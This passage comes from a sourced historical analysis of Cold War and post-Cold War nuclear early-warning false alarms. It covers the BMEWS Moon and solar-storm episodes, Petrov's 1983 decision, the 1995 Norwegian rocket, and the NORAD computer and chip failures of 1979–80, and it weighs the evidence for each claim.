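The Air Force also worried about its image. The Pentagon kept the November 1961 alert secret. Fryklund reported that it did so partly because it feared the public would think the country had nearly gone to war over an error. In 1963 and 1964 the Air Force made a film stressing presidential control of nuclear weapons, possibly in reaction to *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*. According to the National Security Archive's *The Air Force versus Hollywood*, the Air Force never used the film publicly.

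Still, the histories by Ray and by Wainstein and colleagues were classified, so neither was written to reassure the public. They may share sources, but they differ on whether the Moon appeared in one fan or both, which suggests one is not simply a copy of the other. The people who told the more exciting versions also had interests. CBS wanted a drama, *Time* was profiling a hero, and the Union of Concerned Scientists was campaigning to take missiles off high alert.

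A brief official account can also leave out fear. Wright notes that some versions describe a "sense of panic", and people at NORAD could easily have been frightened for a few minutes without any historian recording it. Aircraft taking off or crews fueling missiles would have involved far more people, so both histories are less likely to have left that out.

In the table, "documented" means an official history supports the claim. "Plausible" means the claim fits the known facts but rests on weaker accounts, and "unsupported" means it lacks good evidence or is wrong.

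| Claim | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The alarm reached the highest level, five | Documented | Ray |
| NORAD and SAC treated it as false | Documented | Wainstein and colleagues; Ray confirms NORAD's part |
| The system reported hundreds of objects | Plausible | Repeated sweeps across the Moon could produce that many |
| The warning was "99.9 percent" certain | Plausible | Possibly a description of level five; not known to be a calculation |
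| Slemon asked where Khrushchev was | Plausible | Khrushchev was in New York, but neither official history mentions the question |
| SAC took some precautions | Plausible | Fryklund, without details |
| An officer solved the puzzle by seeing the Moon | Unsupported | The Moon was probably visible, but the story is second-hand |
| NORAD went to DEFCON 1 | Unsupported | Probably a confusion with alarm level five |
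| Aircraft scrambled and crews fueled missiles | Unsupported | Barasch's account, which also misnames the radar |
| The radar was called White Alice | Unsupported | White Alice was a communications network in Alaska |

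## When have sensors mistaken harmless events for missiles?

BMEWS could filter out the Moon because its echoes came back too late to be from a missile. This method didn't work for the Sun, which emits its own radio waves, and in May 1967 a solar storm disrupted the radars so badly that officers suspected jamming. Later false alarms involved a falling rocket body, a Soviet training launch, sunlight on clouds and a Norwegian research rocket. The sensors probably detected something real each time, and people had a few minutes to work out what it was.

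### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967, one group of sunspots produced three large flares in about an hour and a half. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) describes the accompanying radio burst as the largest of the century at some frequencies. An observatory in Massachusetts measured 373,000 solar flux units (about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts per square meter per hertz) at 606 megahertz. Nobody was measuring the Sun at 440 megahertz, where BMEWS operated, but Knipp and colleagues are almost sure the burst was extreme there too.

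That is a tiny amount of power, but a radar receiver must detect echoes that are weaker still. If the burst was as strong at 440 megahertz as at 606, then by a rough estimate an antenna equally sensitive in every direction would have received about 100 times as much noise from the Sun as a good receiver of the time generated internally. A large radar antenna is about that sensitive, or somewhat less, in directions well away from its beam. Because the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, 100 times the noise would cut the radar's range to about a third, and even 10 times would nearly halve it. With the beam pointing at the Sun, the noise would have been millions of times the receiver's own, and the radar could have detected almost nothing.

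Knipp and colleagues calculate that the Sun was in view of all three BMEWS sites late that day, and that Thule was particularly well aligned with it. But during the strongest bursts, the Sun was about 30 degrees above the horizon at Thule, far higher than either radar fan. Most of the noise there must have entered from outside the main beams, though it could still cause considerable interference.

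The danger was that the radars might be unable to detect missiles, not that they showed false ones. An attacker would have good reason to jam the warning radars first, and commanders regarded full-scale jamming as a potential act of war. Because the Sun was up at all three sites, it could interfere with all of them at once, as deliberate jamming would. Radar operators in the Second World War had also mistaken the Sun for enemy jamming. NORAD had accepted a major upgrade of BMEWS only eight days earlier, so its staff had little experience with the improved system.

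The Air Force had set up a solar forecasting office next to NORAD's command center, inside Cheyenne Mountain, and staffed it around the clock. Using reports from solar observatories, the forecasters persuaded senior officers that the Sun was the likely cause. Nobody seems to have recorded how long this took. Knipp and colleagues credit the office's commander, Colonel C. K. Anderson, and two of the staff, Major Donald Sherry and Captain Lee Snyder.

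The evidence for what SAC did is thin. Some of Knipp's co-authors were there or worked on the analysis afterwards, but they were writing almost fifty years later. They take the detail that bomber crews had their engines running from online tributes to Anderson, who died in 2015. An Air Force account from the early 1980s calls the episode a "near incident" without describing it. Knipp told EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* that detailed records from the bomber bases do not exist, but that some crews apparently went as far as the runway.

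Knipp and colleagues argue that the bombers would have been hard to recall after takeoff, because the storm had disrupted radio communications and SAC trained its crews to "complete the mission" unless they received a clear recall. Fryklund described the opposite rule in 1962, under which crews would turn back unless they received a further order to attack. If SAC still followed that rule in 1967, the crews would have turned back in a radio blackout, though Soviet officers might still have reacted to the takeoff.

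UCAR's *1967 solar storm nearly took U.S. to brink of war* (2016), a press release from an American atmospheric research organization, overstates the danger. In it, Knipp says only that the impact would probably have been "much greater" without the forecasters. It is also unclear whether anybody reported the jamming as an attack, and without such a report this was not a false alarm in the strict sense.

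Solar noise can also create false targets. On 15 July 2002, after another flare, staff at a NORAD radar site reported that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning it had detected several incoming objects. By then, Air Force forecasters were warning of solar radio bursts. The Pentagon had expanded its solar forecasting after 1967, partly because of what had happened to BMEWS.

### Mount Hebo, October 1979

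At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command center telephoned Colonel William Odom, Zbigniew Brzezinski's military assistant, and connected him to a threat assessment conference. A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, one of three on the West Coast used to detect submarine-launched missiles, had reported a launch with high confidence.

Odom (1979) called the experience "very chilling" in a memo to Brzezinski that same day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (the SIOP was the US nuclear war plan). NORAD's staff kept repeating that they had high confidence in the system, while Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

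The duty officer at the Pentagon was supposed to open a NUCFLASH conference, which would have added Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered it but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The alarm ended within minutes, partly because nothing arrived. Odom told Brzezinski that the White House could have connected him and the president immediately, but that the data would have been too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision.

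The danger was probably smaller than it sounds. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes Odom waiting for a missile to strike and set off a cataclysm. Odom's memo puts the predicted impact 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Officers could hardly have relied on a single radar to predict the impact point exactly, but a lone missile headed for the Pacific would have been an unlikely way to start a war.

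Hart and Goldwater reported a year later that the radar had picked up a rocket body that was in a low orbit and close to falling back to Earth. Its path, like a missile's and unlike an ordinary satellite's, met the ground.

The object's speed should still have shown that it wasn't a missile, since an object in low orbit travels at nearly 8 kilometers a second, while a missile with a range of 2,400 kilometers needs only about 4.5. Odom (1979) raised a similar objection two days after the alarm, telling Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the radar's software should distinguish falling objects from submarine-launched missiles. Investigators had found no malfunction. They had considered a falling Soviet space object, but further work had made that look less probable, and Odom thought the cause might never be known.

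Hart and Goldwater may have had the results of a longer investigation, although they do not describe one. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* also calls the object a space object. That remains the most likely explanation, but Odom's second memo makes it hard to treat as settled.

Odom recalled a similar report from a few weeks earlier. PARCS, a powerful radar in North Dakota, had tracked something with "high confidence", and the Joint Staff later identified it as a falling space object. A radar can detect and track an object with high confidence without establishing that it is a missile, but somebody hearing the phrase on the telephone at 4 a.m. could easily think a missile had been confirmed.

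### A Soviet training launch, March 1980

The next threat assessment conference prompted by a sensor detection concerned real missiles. Hart and Goldwater record that on 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four SS-N-6 missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, to train its troops. One of them produced an unusual "threat fan", which is the area on the map where a missile might land, estimated from the part of its flight that the sensors have observed.

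In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that launches from that area were not unusual, but that the fan for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference opened at 9:32 p.m. Washington time on 14 March (15 March in Greenwich) and ended five minutes later, when the officers established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom mentions only two missile tracks, not four, and the difference remains unexplained.

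Geography helps explain the mistake. Kamchatka lies northeast of the Kurils, and the shortest routes to Alaska and Oregon also start towards the northeast. While the engine is still burning, nobody can be sure where the missile will land, because a few more seconds of thrust can carry it hundreds of kilometers farther. A small error in the measured direction also widens the area where it might land. That area shrinks as the flight goes on and the engine stops.

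The missile, an SS-N-6, could not have reached most of this fan. It could fly at most about 3,000 kilometers, while Oregon is about 6,000 kilometers from the Kurils and Anchorage almost 4,000. Only the western end of Alaska's Aleutian Islands was within reach. Either the officers did not yet know the missile's type, or the computer projected its path without using that information.

SAC had changed the readiness of its forces at 9:30, two minutes before the conference began, and the president's airborne command post started to taxi at 9:32. Odom thought the duty officers might not have needed the conference, but after listening to the call he considered it prudent.

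*False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memo to President Carter that June, put routine Soviet test launches at about 50 or 60 a year. Most flew in harmless directions, and the duty officers quickly dismissed them. A few looked threatening long enough for SAC to alert crews or start engines. Brown regarded these frequent precautions as a consequence of keeping the bombers on the ground, since they had to be able to leave quickly. A Soviet training exercise could therefore change the readiness of American nuclear forces for a few minutes.

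### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

American early-warning satellites observe the Earth from above the equator, and each can see almost half of its surface. The Soviet Union's first system, Oko ("eye"), was instead designed to see American missiles from the side, against the blackness of space.

The Soviet Union put nine satellites into long, narrow, 12-hour orbits. Each satellite passed close to the Earth over the Southern Hemisphere, then climbed almost a tenth of the way to the Moon over the Northern Hemisphere. It moved slowest near the top of its orbit, so it spent most of its time there. Once a day, each satellite reached its highest point over northern Europe, from which the missile fields in the United States appeared near the Earth's edge. The satellites took turns watching the missile fields.

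Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain how this was meant to prevent false alarms. Sunlight reflecting off the ground or low clouds would have to travel a long way through the lower atmosphere to reach the satellite. Water vapor and carbon dioxide in the air absorb some infrared wavelengths strongly, and a missile's exhaust happens to be brightest at those same wavelengths. A detector tuned to them should therefore see a dark Earth and a bright missile. The disadvantage was that the air would also hide the missile until it had climbed at least 10 to 15 kilometers, so the satellite would miss about the first minute of its flight. (Forden and colleagues put the top of the orbit at about 32,000 kilometers. A 12-hour orbit with a low point of 1,200 kilometers must actually reach about 39,000.)

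Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, when the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, computers on the ground reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden and colleagues think the satellite had detected sunlight reflected by scattered high clouds over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. High clouds lie above most of the air that would absorb the reflected light. Around the equinox, the Sun, the missile field and the satellite could also line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors, sending far more light towards the satellite than usual. As different clouds caught the light, the computers counted further launches.

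Forden and colleagues, who present this as a reconstruction, write that a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom would have led to the Sun. That cannot be right, because the satellite saw Montana near the edge of the Earth. Its line of sight there ran almost along the horizon, so the Sun would have had to be on the horizon too, but it was early afternoon in Montana and the Sun was about 40 degrees up. The Sun was roughly on the opposite side of the sky from the satellite, which favors a reflection, though the reflecting surfaces would have had to tilt by perhaps 10 to 20 degrees. Cloud tops are uneven, so the explanation may still be correct, but the alignment was looser than they describe.

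#### Petrov's reasons

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the satellite control center, a bunker south of Moscow, and checking such warnings was his job. He looked for visual confirmation of a launch, then decided the alarm was false. His best-known reason was the small number of missiles. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Petrov had heard many times that an American attack would be massive. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that ground radars showed nothing.

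Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm vary in strength. The small number of missiles reported was good evidence against the large attack that Soviet planners expected, but not against a small strike on the Soviet leadership. He also could not have used this argument if the clouds had produced hundreds of reports. He had good reason to distrust the satellites, which had been in service for about a year at most. The lack of radar detections became strong evidence only about 15 minutes after the supposed launch, when a real ICBM would have risen above the radars' horizon.

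Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered people there calling him for more information. Podvig writes that Petrov told the higher command center he considered the alarm false. These accounts are consistent if the computers sent the alarm up the chain and Petrov then told his superiors not to believe it. Forden estimates that the episode probably lasted less than ten minutes.

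#### Did Petrov prevent a war?

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that the alarm "could very easily" have led to nuclear war. US-Soviet relations were bad. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and NATO was preparing an exercise called Able Archer that some Soviet leaders feared might be cover for an invasion.

But Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had confirmed the alarm, three higher command centers could still have questioned it before the country's leaders considered the preliminary command. Podvig does not think the leaders' agreement would have been especially hard to get, because that command does not launch any missiles. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and none would have occurred, because the five reported missiles were patches of sunlit cloud.

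The best-known exception to this procedure was Perimeter, a backup system the Soviet Union was developing to carry launch orders to the missiles if an attack destroyed the leadership. After a preliminary command, staff at a reserve command post might have been able to order a launch themselves, but this too would have required detecting nuclear explosions, as well as losing contact with the leaders and the General Staff. Soviet planners discussed a fully automatic version, but according to Podvig, documents show that the system never operated that way.

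Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the satellites had reported hundreds of missiles. In Podvig's account, such a report would have made a preliminary command more likely, but the leaders would normally still have waited for explosions. Podvig's reading fits better with what is known about the Soviet system, but it isn't certain, because the system could technically have launched on warning and nobody outside Russia has the documents to show how the leaders would have behaved that night. Podvig also co-wrote the 2000 article, which called the incident "all but disastrous" and described the launch arrangements of 1983 as unclear.

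The most defensible claim is that Petrov stopped a false alarm early, during a tense period, even though his equipment indicated a real attack. Without his report, senior officers would have had to recognize the error themselves, and leaders might have moved their forces to a more dangerous state of alert in the meantime.

Investigators examined Petrov's conduct, and he believed they wanted to blame him for faults in a system the military had rushed into service. The Soviet Union modified the hardware and software, and from about the following year it kept another early-warning satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic. The second satellite used the same kind of infrared sensor, so its confirmation was not fully independent. But it viewed the missile fields from a different direction, and a reflection bright enough to cause a false alarm on one satellite would almost certainly miss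 the other.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had launched more than 600 research rockets since 1962, but none this large.

David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* reconstructed the Russian response three years later, largely from interviews. Roberts (1998) put Hoffman's full article into the Congressional Record as part of *NATO Expansion*, a speech to the US Senate. On 21 December 1994, the Norwegian foreign ministry had written to neighboring countries, including Russia, to announce a launch between 15 January and 10 February, depending on the weather. Earlier notices of this kind had reached Russia's radar crews, but this one got lost somewhere in the Russian bureaucracy.

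#### Why it looked like a Trident

Russian radar could measure the Black Brant rocket's height and speed but not its shape, and Forden and colleagues show how closely its height and speed resembled those of a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. The rocket's first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third also burned out below the radar's horizon, but it was moving fast enough to coast into view behind the rest of the rocket, where it looked like the discarded first stage of a Trident. The fourth stage then climbed at about the same height and speed as a Trident's second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the point where a Trident would.

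The rocket was flying away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that American ICBMs would take from their silos to Moscow. Soviet and Russian planners had long worried that an attack might begin with a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere to blind the radars, and a warhead for that purpose would not need to fly towards Russia.

General Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the radar forces, later said that on a different trajectory the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometers, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is about 1,850 kilometers from Andøya, well within that range. The submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula were closer still, five or six minutes away.

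Nikolai Devyanin, chief designer of the Russian nuclear briefcase, told Hoffman that the radar operators could have been reprimanded for a false alarm. But they also remembered 1987, when Mathias Rust, a young German, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defenses and landed beside the Kremlin, humiliating the military. So they reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty reasoned in much the same way and passed the alert on.

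#### Yeltsin's briefcase

The alert activated three briefcases, known as Cheget, belonging to President Boris Yeltsin, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. The three men talked by telephone and followed the rocket on their terminals. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "little black case" for the first time. The Nuclear Museum lists no other known occasion when a Russian leader has activated a Cheget in an emergency.

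The nuclear briefcase connects the president to his advisers, displays the warning data, and lets them authorize the military to fire, but it does not launch missiles itself. According to Podvig, its users would send only the preliminary command. None of the published accounts gives good evidence that Yeltsin sent it.

Yeltsin probably also had some reassuring information. In 1995 the Oko satellite system, which had caused the 1983 false alarm, was monitoring the American missile fields around the clock and would have detected a large launch within minutes. Because Russia has never published the data, Forden infers from the satellites' orbits that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack on the way. The satellites could not monitor the oceans, so they could not rule out Tridents launched from the Atlantic or Pacific.

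The Russians reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, roughly the time it needed to reach its maximum height, which Postol (2015) gives as 1,400 kilometers. They could have calculated several minutes earlier that it would not land in Russia. But that would not have ruled out an explosion high above the atmosphere, which may be why they kept watching.

#### How serious was it?

Peter Pry, a former CIA officer, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, which collects accounts from both countries, quotes an American expert who wrote in 2013 that a global nuclear war "almost started by mistake". Forden writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack, although that is hard to reconcile with his conclusion about what Yeltsin's display showed.

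Vladimir Dvorkin, who then ran a leading Russian military research institute, told Hoffman that there had been no danger at all because no leader would launch over a single missile. Many Russians thought Yeltsin had mentioned the briefcase to distract attention from the war in Chechnya, which was going badly. But Dvorkin spoke for an institution that had been embarrassed. He also later urged the American and Russian presidents to give up launch on warning, so he did think the general risk was real.

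Accounts differ on how Russian strategic forces responded. Nuclear analyst Bruce Blair said they received a signal to increase their readiness before the alert ended. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told Congress in 1996 that there had been some kind of alert but "not a full strategic alert", and described it as heightened "strategic inquisitiveness". The two statements are compatible if the signal was modest, and neither is evidence that missile crews were about to fire.

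Suspicion continued after the alert ended. Hours later, unnamed sources in the Russian defense ministry were still saying it was too soon to know whether somebody had launched the rocket to test Russia's early-warning system, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Norwegian officials could not understand how anyone had misread a flight they had announced in advance.

The low political tension of early 1995 probably mattered as much as the satellites. Nobody in Moscow had reason to expect an American attack, so a single missile made little sense as the start of one. Theodore Postol, the American physicist who helped work out why the rocket resembled a Trident, has argued that the same radar track would have been far more dangerous during a crisis.

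## How have computers reported attacks that no sensor had seen?

Some false alarms came from faults in the warning system's own equipment, rather than from real objects like the clouds over Montana or the rocket from Norway. In those cases, officers needed information that had reached them without passing through the faulty equipment.

### Dead lines, November 1961

At about 5 a.m. on 24 November 1961, lights on a signal board in SAC's underground headquarters near Omaha showed that something had gone wrong with BMEWS. According to Fryklund, the officers on duty knew that an enemy might well begin a large attack by destroying the radars. They informed General Power and called air defense headquarters in Colorado Springs to check, but those lines were dead as well.

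Nobody had reported a missile, and there were reasons to doubt that an attack had begun. Although the Berlin crisis was at its height, US intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations and thought the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to damage the United States. But the links had several backup circuits, which in theory could not all fail together. Power picked up the red telephone to SAC's bases and ordered the alert bombers to taxi to the runways.

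Contact returned after just over four minutes. SAC still let the bombers continue to the runways as a precaution, and 12½ minutes after Power's order the full alert force was ready to take off. Power then returned it to routine alert.

The backup lines all ran through one point, and the trouble occurred there. Later accounts identify that point as a telephone relay station in Colorado where a motor had overheated. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event makes supposedly independent safeguards fail together.

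Suppose, for illustration, that each of two lines is out of service for one hour in a thousand. If the lines fail independently, both will be out at once for one hour in a million, or about an hour a century. But if both pass through a relay station that is out for one hour in ten thousand, SAC will lose them together for nearly an hour every year.

SAC's officers may have made a similar mistake with their evidence. The dead telephone lines to Colorado Springs seemed to confirm the trouble with the radars. But in 1960 the Air Force had chosen to send BMEWS warnings to SAC through NORAD. If it was still doing so, a single break between Omaha and Colorado Springs would have cut off both the warnings and the telephones, and the dead lines added nothing to what the signal board had already shown. By the time Fryklund's article appeared, the lines no longer met at any point.

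### A test tape, October 1962

The next alarm involved simulated data and came during the Cuban missile crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan reconstructed it in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. During the crisis, NORAD had hurriedly turned several radars towards Cuba, including one at Moorestown, New Jersey, where RCA had built a tracker of the type used in BMEWS.

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 October 1962, Moorestown's operators told NORAD by telephone that a missile launched from Cuba would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. The flight would take only about six minutes, so there was almost no time to investigate. NORAD learned that the warning was false when 9:02 passed and nobody reported an explosion.

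The operators were running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. A satellite in orbit has no point of impact, so the predicted impact at Tampa presumably came from the tape. The satellite's echo would have made the simulation more convincing, because an operator who suspected the tape could check the radar and find a real object.

According to Sagan, neighboring radars that might have shown the report to be false were not operating, and Moorestown had not received its usual notice of passing satellites because the staff who supplied it had other work during the crisis. The crisis had made a false alarm harder to recognize just when the forces that might respond to one were at their most ready. At about the same hour, Radio Moscow began broadcasting Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles.

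### Simulated missiles on live displays, November 1979

By the late 1970s NORAD relied on computers to combine data from all its sensors, and computer errors could set off conferences of senior officers. In June 1978 the Pentagon held a seven-minute threat assessment conference that ended when NORAD found a computer error at PARCS, the radar in North Dakota. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Brzezinski that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start. PARCS came near the end of the warning sequence, so other sensors should have detected real missiles first.

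On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays falsely showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the Pentagon opened a threat assessment conference.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Harold Brown's explanation of what happened next. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute their officers had noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles.

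Brown wrote that the officers conclusively judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The National Security Archive says that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD reached its conclusion after eight minutes. The two times may refer to different steps, such as the conference's judgment and NORAD's formal assessment.

Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the warning did not look like a local glitch because it appeared at several command posts. But the other posts were displaying what NORAD had sent them, so their agreement was no better evidence than NORAD's display alone.

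#### Why "the wrong tape" is misleading

NORAD had been testing its new computer system, the 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". The Pentagon's briefings led newspapers to report that somebody at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the live warning system by mistake. Many writers still repeat this account, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

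The story of the tape has some basis. According to the State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), a cable briefing NATO allies, part of a recorded test scenario had gone out from NORAD by mistake. Somebody had meant to run the recording, but nobody could explain how its contents had reached the live displays.

In March 1980, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, was still unsure whether human error, computer error or both had caused the false alarm, and he later acknowledged that NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure. Brown had already assured Carter that it could not happen again, because staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The rule was sensible, but it was hard to be certain it would work when nobody knew exactly what had gone wrong.

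NORAD had recognized the risk of testing on a live computer. Its officers told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer but had not received one for lack of funds.

#### What the forces did

Some accounts probably overstate the US response. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Inter Press Service, 2019) reports that the bombers and missiles went on full alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews were on the highest alert. But Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force, and the State Department's cable matches his account.

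Both documents defended the system, but Brown's was secret and addressed to a president who could have checked it. Forden reports that the underground launch centers for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. His account and Brown's can both be true if the crews got a message but no order to change their readiness. Bomber crews did go to their planes during the June 1980 alarms, and some writers may have confused the episodes.

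No one disputes that the fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, and Brown counted those takeoffs among the mistakes. He told Carter that the Pentagon was reviewing the procedures for launching both.

### Brezhnev's complaint

On 13 November, Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Vance sent Carter the full text that evening (Vance, 1979). Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism allowed such incidents. He wrote that such errors must be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent".

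Brezhnev was particularly troubled by reports that nobody had told Carter or the defense secretary about the alert. He wrote that the world could find itself on the edge of a precipice "without the knowledge of the President". Those reports were based on statements the Pentagon had made to reassure the public. In the press report excerpted in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), officials said they had treated the alert skeptically and had not thought it urgent enough to notify the country's leaders.

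Carter's advisers disagreed about how to respond to Brezhnev's letter. NATO was about to decide whether to station new American missiles in Europe, and the Soviet news agency TASS had begun making the same points in public. In a memo titled *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom called the letter "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, opposed sending any reply. Brzezinski wrote in the margin of the memo that Shulman was right.

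Shulman, a State Department adviser, also thought the complaint had some merit. In a memo to Vance (State Department, 1979), he wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them was disturbing. He asked whether Americans would not worry about a similar alarm in the Soviet Union. He had also noticed that the official procedure for an all-out attack did not include notifying the secretary of state.

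The United States replied on 4 December, calling Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisting that American forces were under reliable control. According to the National Security Archive, Vance approved this version by accident and disliked it. The Soviet government answered two weeks later that it had acted out of "profound and natural concern", not to start an argument.

Moscow's concern could have been real even if Odom was right that it saw a chance to influence NATO. Brezhnev had asked a fair question about the mechanism, and NORAD didn't know the answer.

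### The call at 3 a.m.

In the best-known story about these alarms, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, published the story in 1996, saying Brzezinski had told it to him, and the National Security Archive reprints it. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

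In Gates's version, military exercise tapes caused the alarm, which suggests a date of 9 November 1979. But that alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, when Brzezinski was unlikely to have been in bed. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, dates the call to 3 June 1980, although the version of the article that Inter Press Service carried a few days earlier dates it to 9 November.

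The June date fits better in some ways. That alarm began just before 2:30 a.m., and the number of missiles on SAC's display rose from 200 to 2,020 in about six minutes, similar to the jump in the story. But the National Security Archive quotes a note in which Odom wrote of the June conference, "I monitored the call last night – eerie." Odom would have had little reason to describe it that way if he had telephoned Brzezinski three times that night about an all-out attack.

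Odom's papers record another night-time call, at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, about the radar at Mount Hebo. Odom had to explain the incident to Brzezinski later that day, so Brzezinski had evidently not been on the line. Brzezinski may have combined several alarms in memory, or received a call that does not appear in the known records. Either way, his story is poor evidence of how close the United States came to retaliating on any particular night.

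### Zeros and twos, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. Hart and Goldwater explain that these routine messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A device called a multiplexer assembled the messages. In the spring of 1980, one of its chips began to fail now and then, replacing some of the zeros with twos.

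The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when for a few seconds SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the backup command post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD started to investigate.

The fault returned on 3 June and lasted much longer. The times and counts below come from Hart and Goldwater, a memo that Brown sent Carter on 7 June, and *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology (Budura, 1980). The chronology's clock times for 3 June are an hour off, but the minutes closely match the senators' account. The four-digit form of each count is a reconstruction that makes the error easier to see.

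| Time in Washington | Display | Missiles shown | Count NORAD meant to send | Count that arrived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC | 2 from submarines | 0000 | 0002 |
| 18 seconds later | SAC | 200 from submarines | 0000 | 0200 |
| 2:31 | SAC | 2,020 ICBMs | 0000 | 2020 |
| 2:37 | Pentagon | 200 from submarines | 0000 | 0200 |
| Soon after 2:39 | Pentagon | 220 ICBMs | 0000 | 0220 |

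According to the Pentagon's display, the 220 ICBMs had already landed.

SAC's staff telephoned NORAD after the first counts appeared, and NORAD replied that it had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft at 2:27 and start their engines. The display soon cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard. ICBMs then appeared on the display.

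The Pentagon's duty officer opened a missile display conference at 2:39, and NORAD judged the information false about a minute later. The last false counts appeared at about 2:43. The duty officer still escalated to a threat assessment conference at 2:49, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

If so, it was an awkward way to do it, because a conference at that level also triggered precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off at 2:51 and stayed up for several hours. Two minutes later, the Atlantic Command mistakenly reported signs of submarine missiles. NORAD then formally answered "no", and the conference ended at 2:57. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position but did not take off.

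### Why the displays disagreed

The multiplexer sent each command post its own copy of the message, and the failing chip changed digits at random. One post might receive a false count of submarine missiles, another a false count of ICBMs, and a third only zeros. The backup post in Maryland, which had shown 9,000 missiles on 28 May, showed none on 3 June.

This disagreement between the displays helped the officers. In 1979 the other command posts had received NORAD's simulated attack, so their displays seemed to corroborate one another. In 1980 an officer at SAC could call the Pentagon and learn that its display differed from SAC's. The counts also changed in ways that did not fit an unfolding attack.

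The sensors provided the strongest evidence that there was no attack. NORAD's own display received satellite and radar data before the multiplexer handled it, and correctly showed no missiles. SAC and the Pentagon could also see data directly from the satellites and from PAVE PAWS, which should have detected any submarine-launched missiles, and those displays were empty too. All the false counts had arrived on the circuits from NORAD.

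But NORAD's officers, who were best qualified to spot a discrepancy, could not see the data they were sending to other posts. When SAC reported 200 missiles, they could only answer that they had none. The Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), an August memo from Brown to Carter, concedes that the officers had assumed the other posts were seeing the same data as they were.

### Finding the chip

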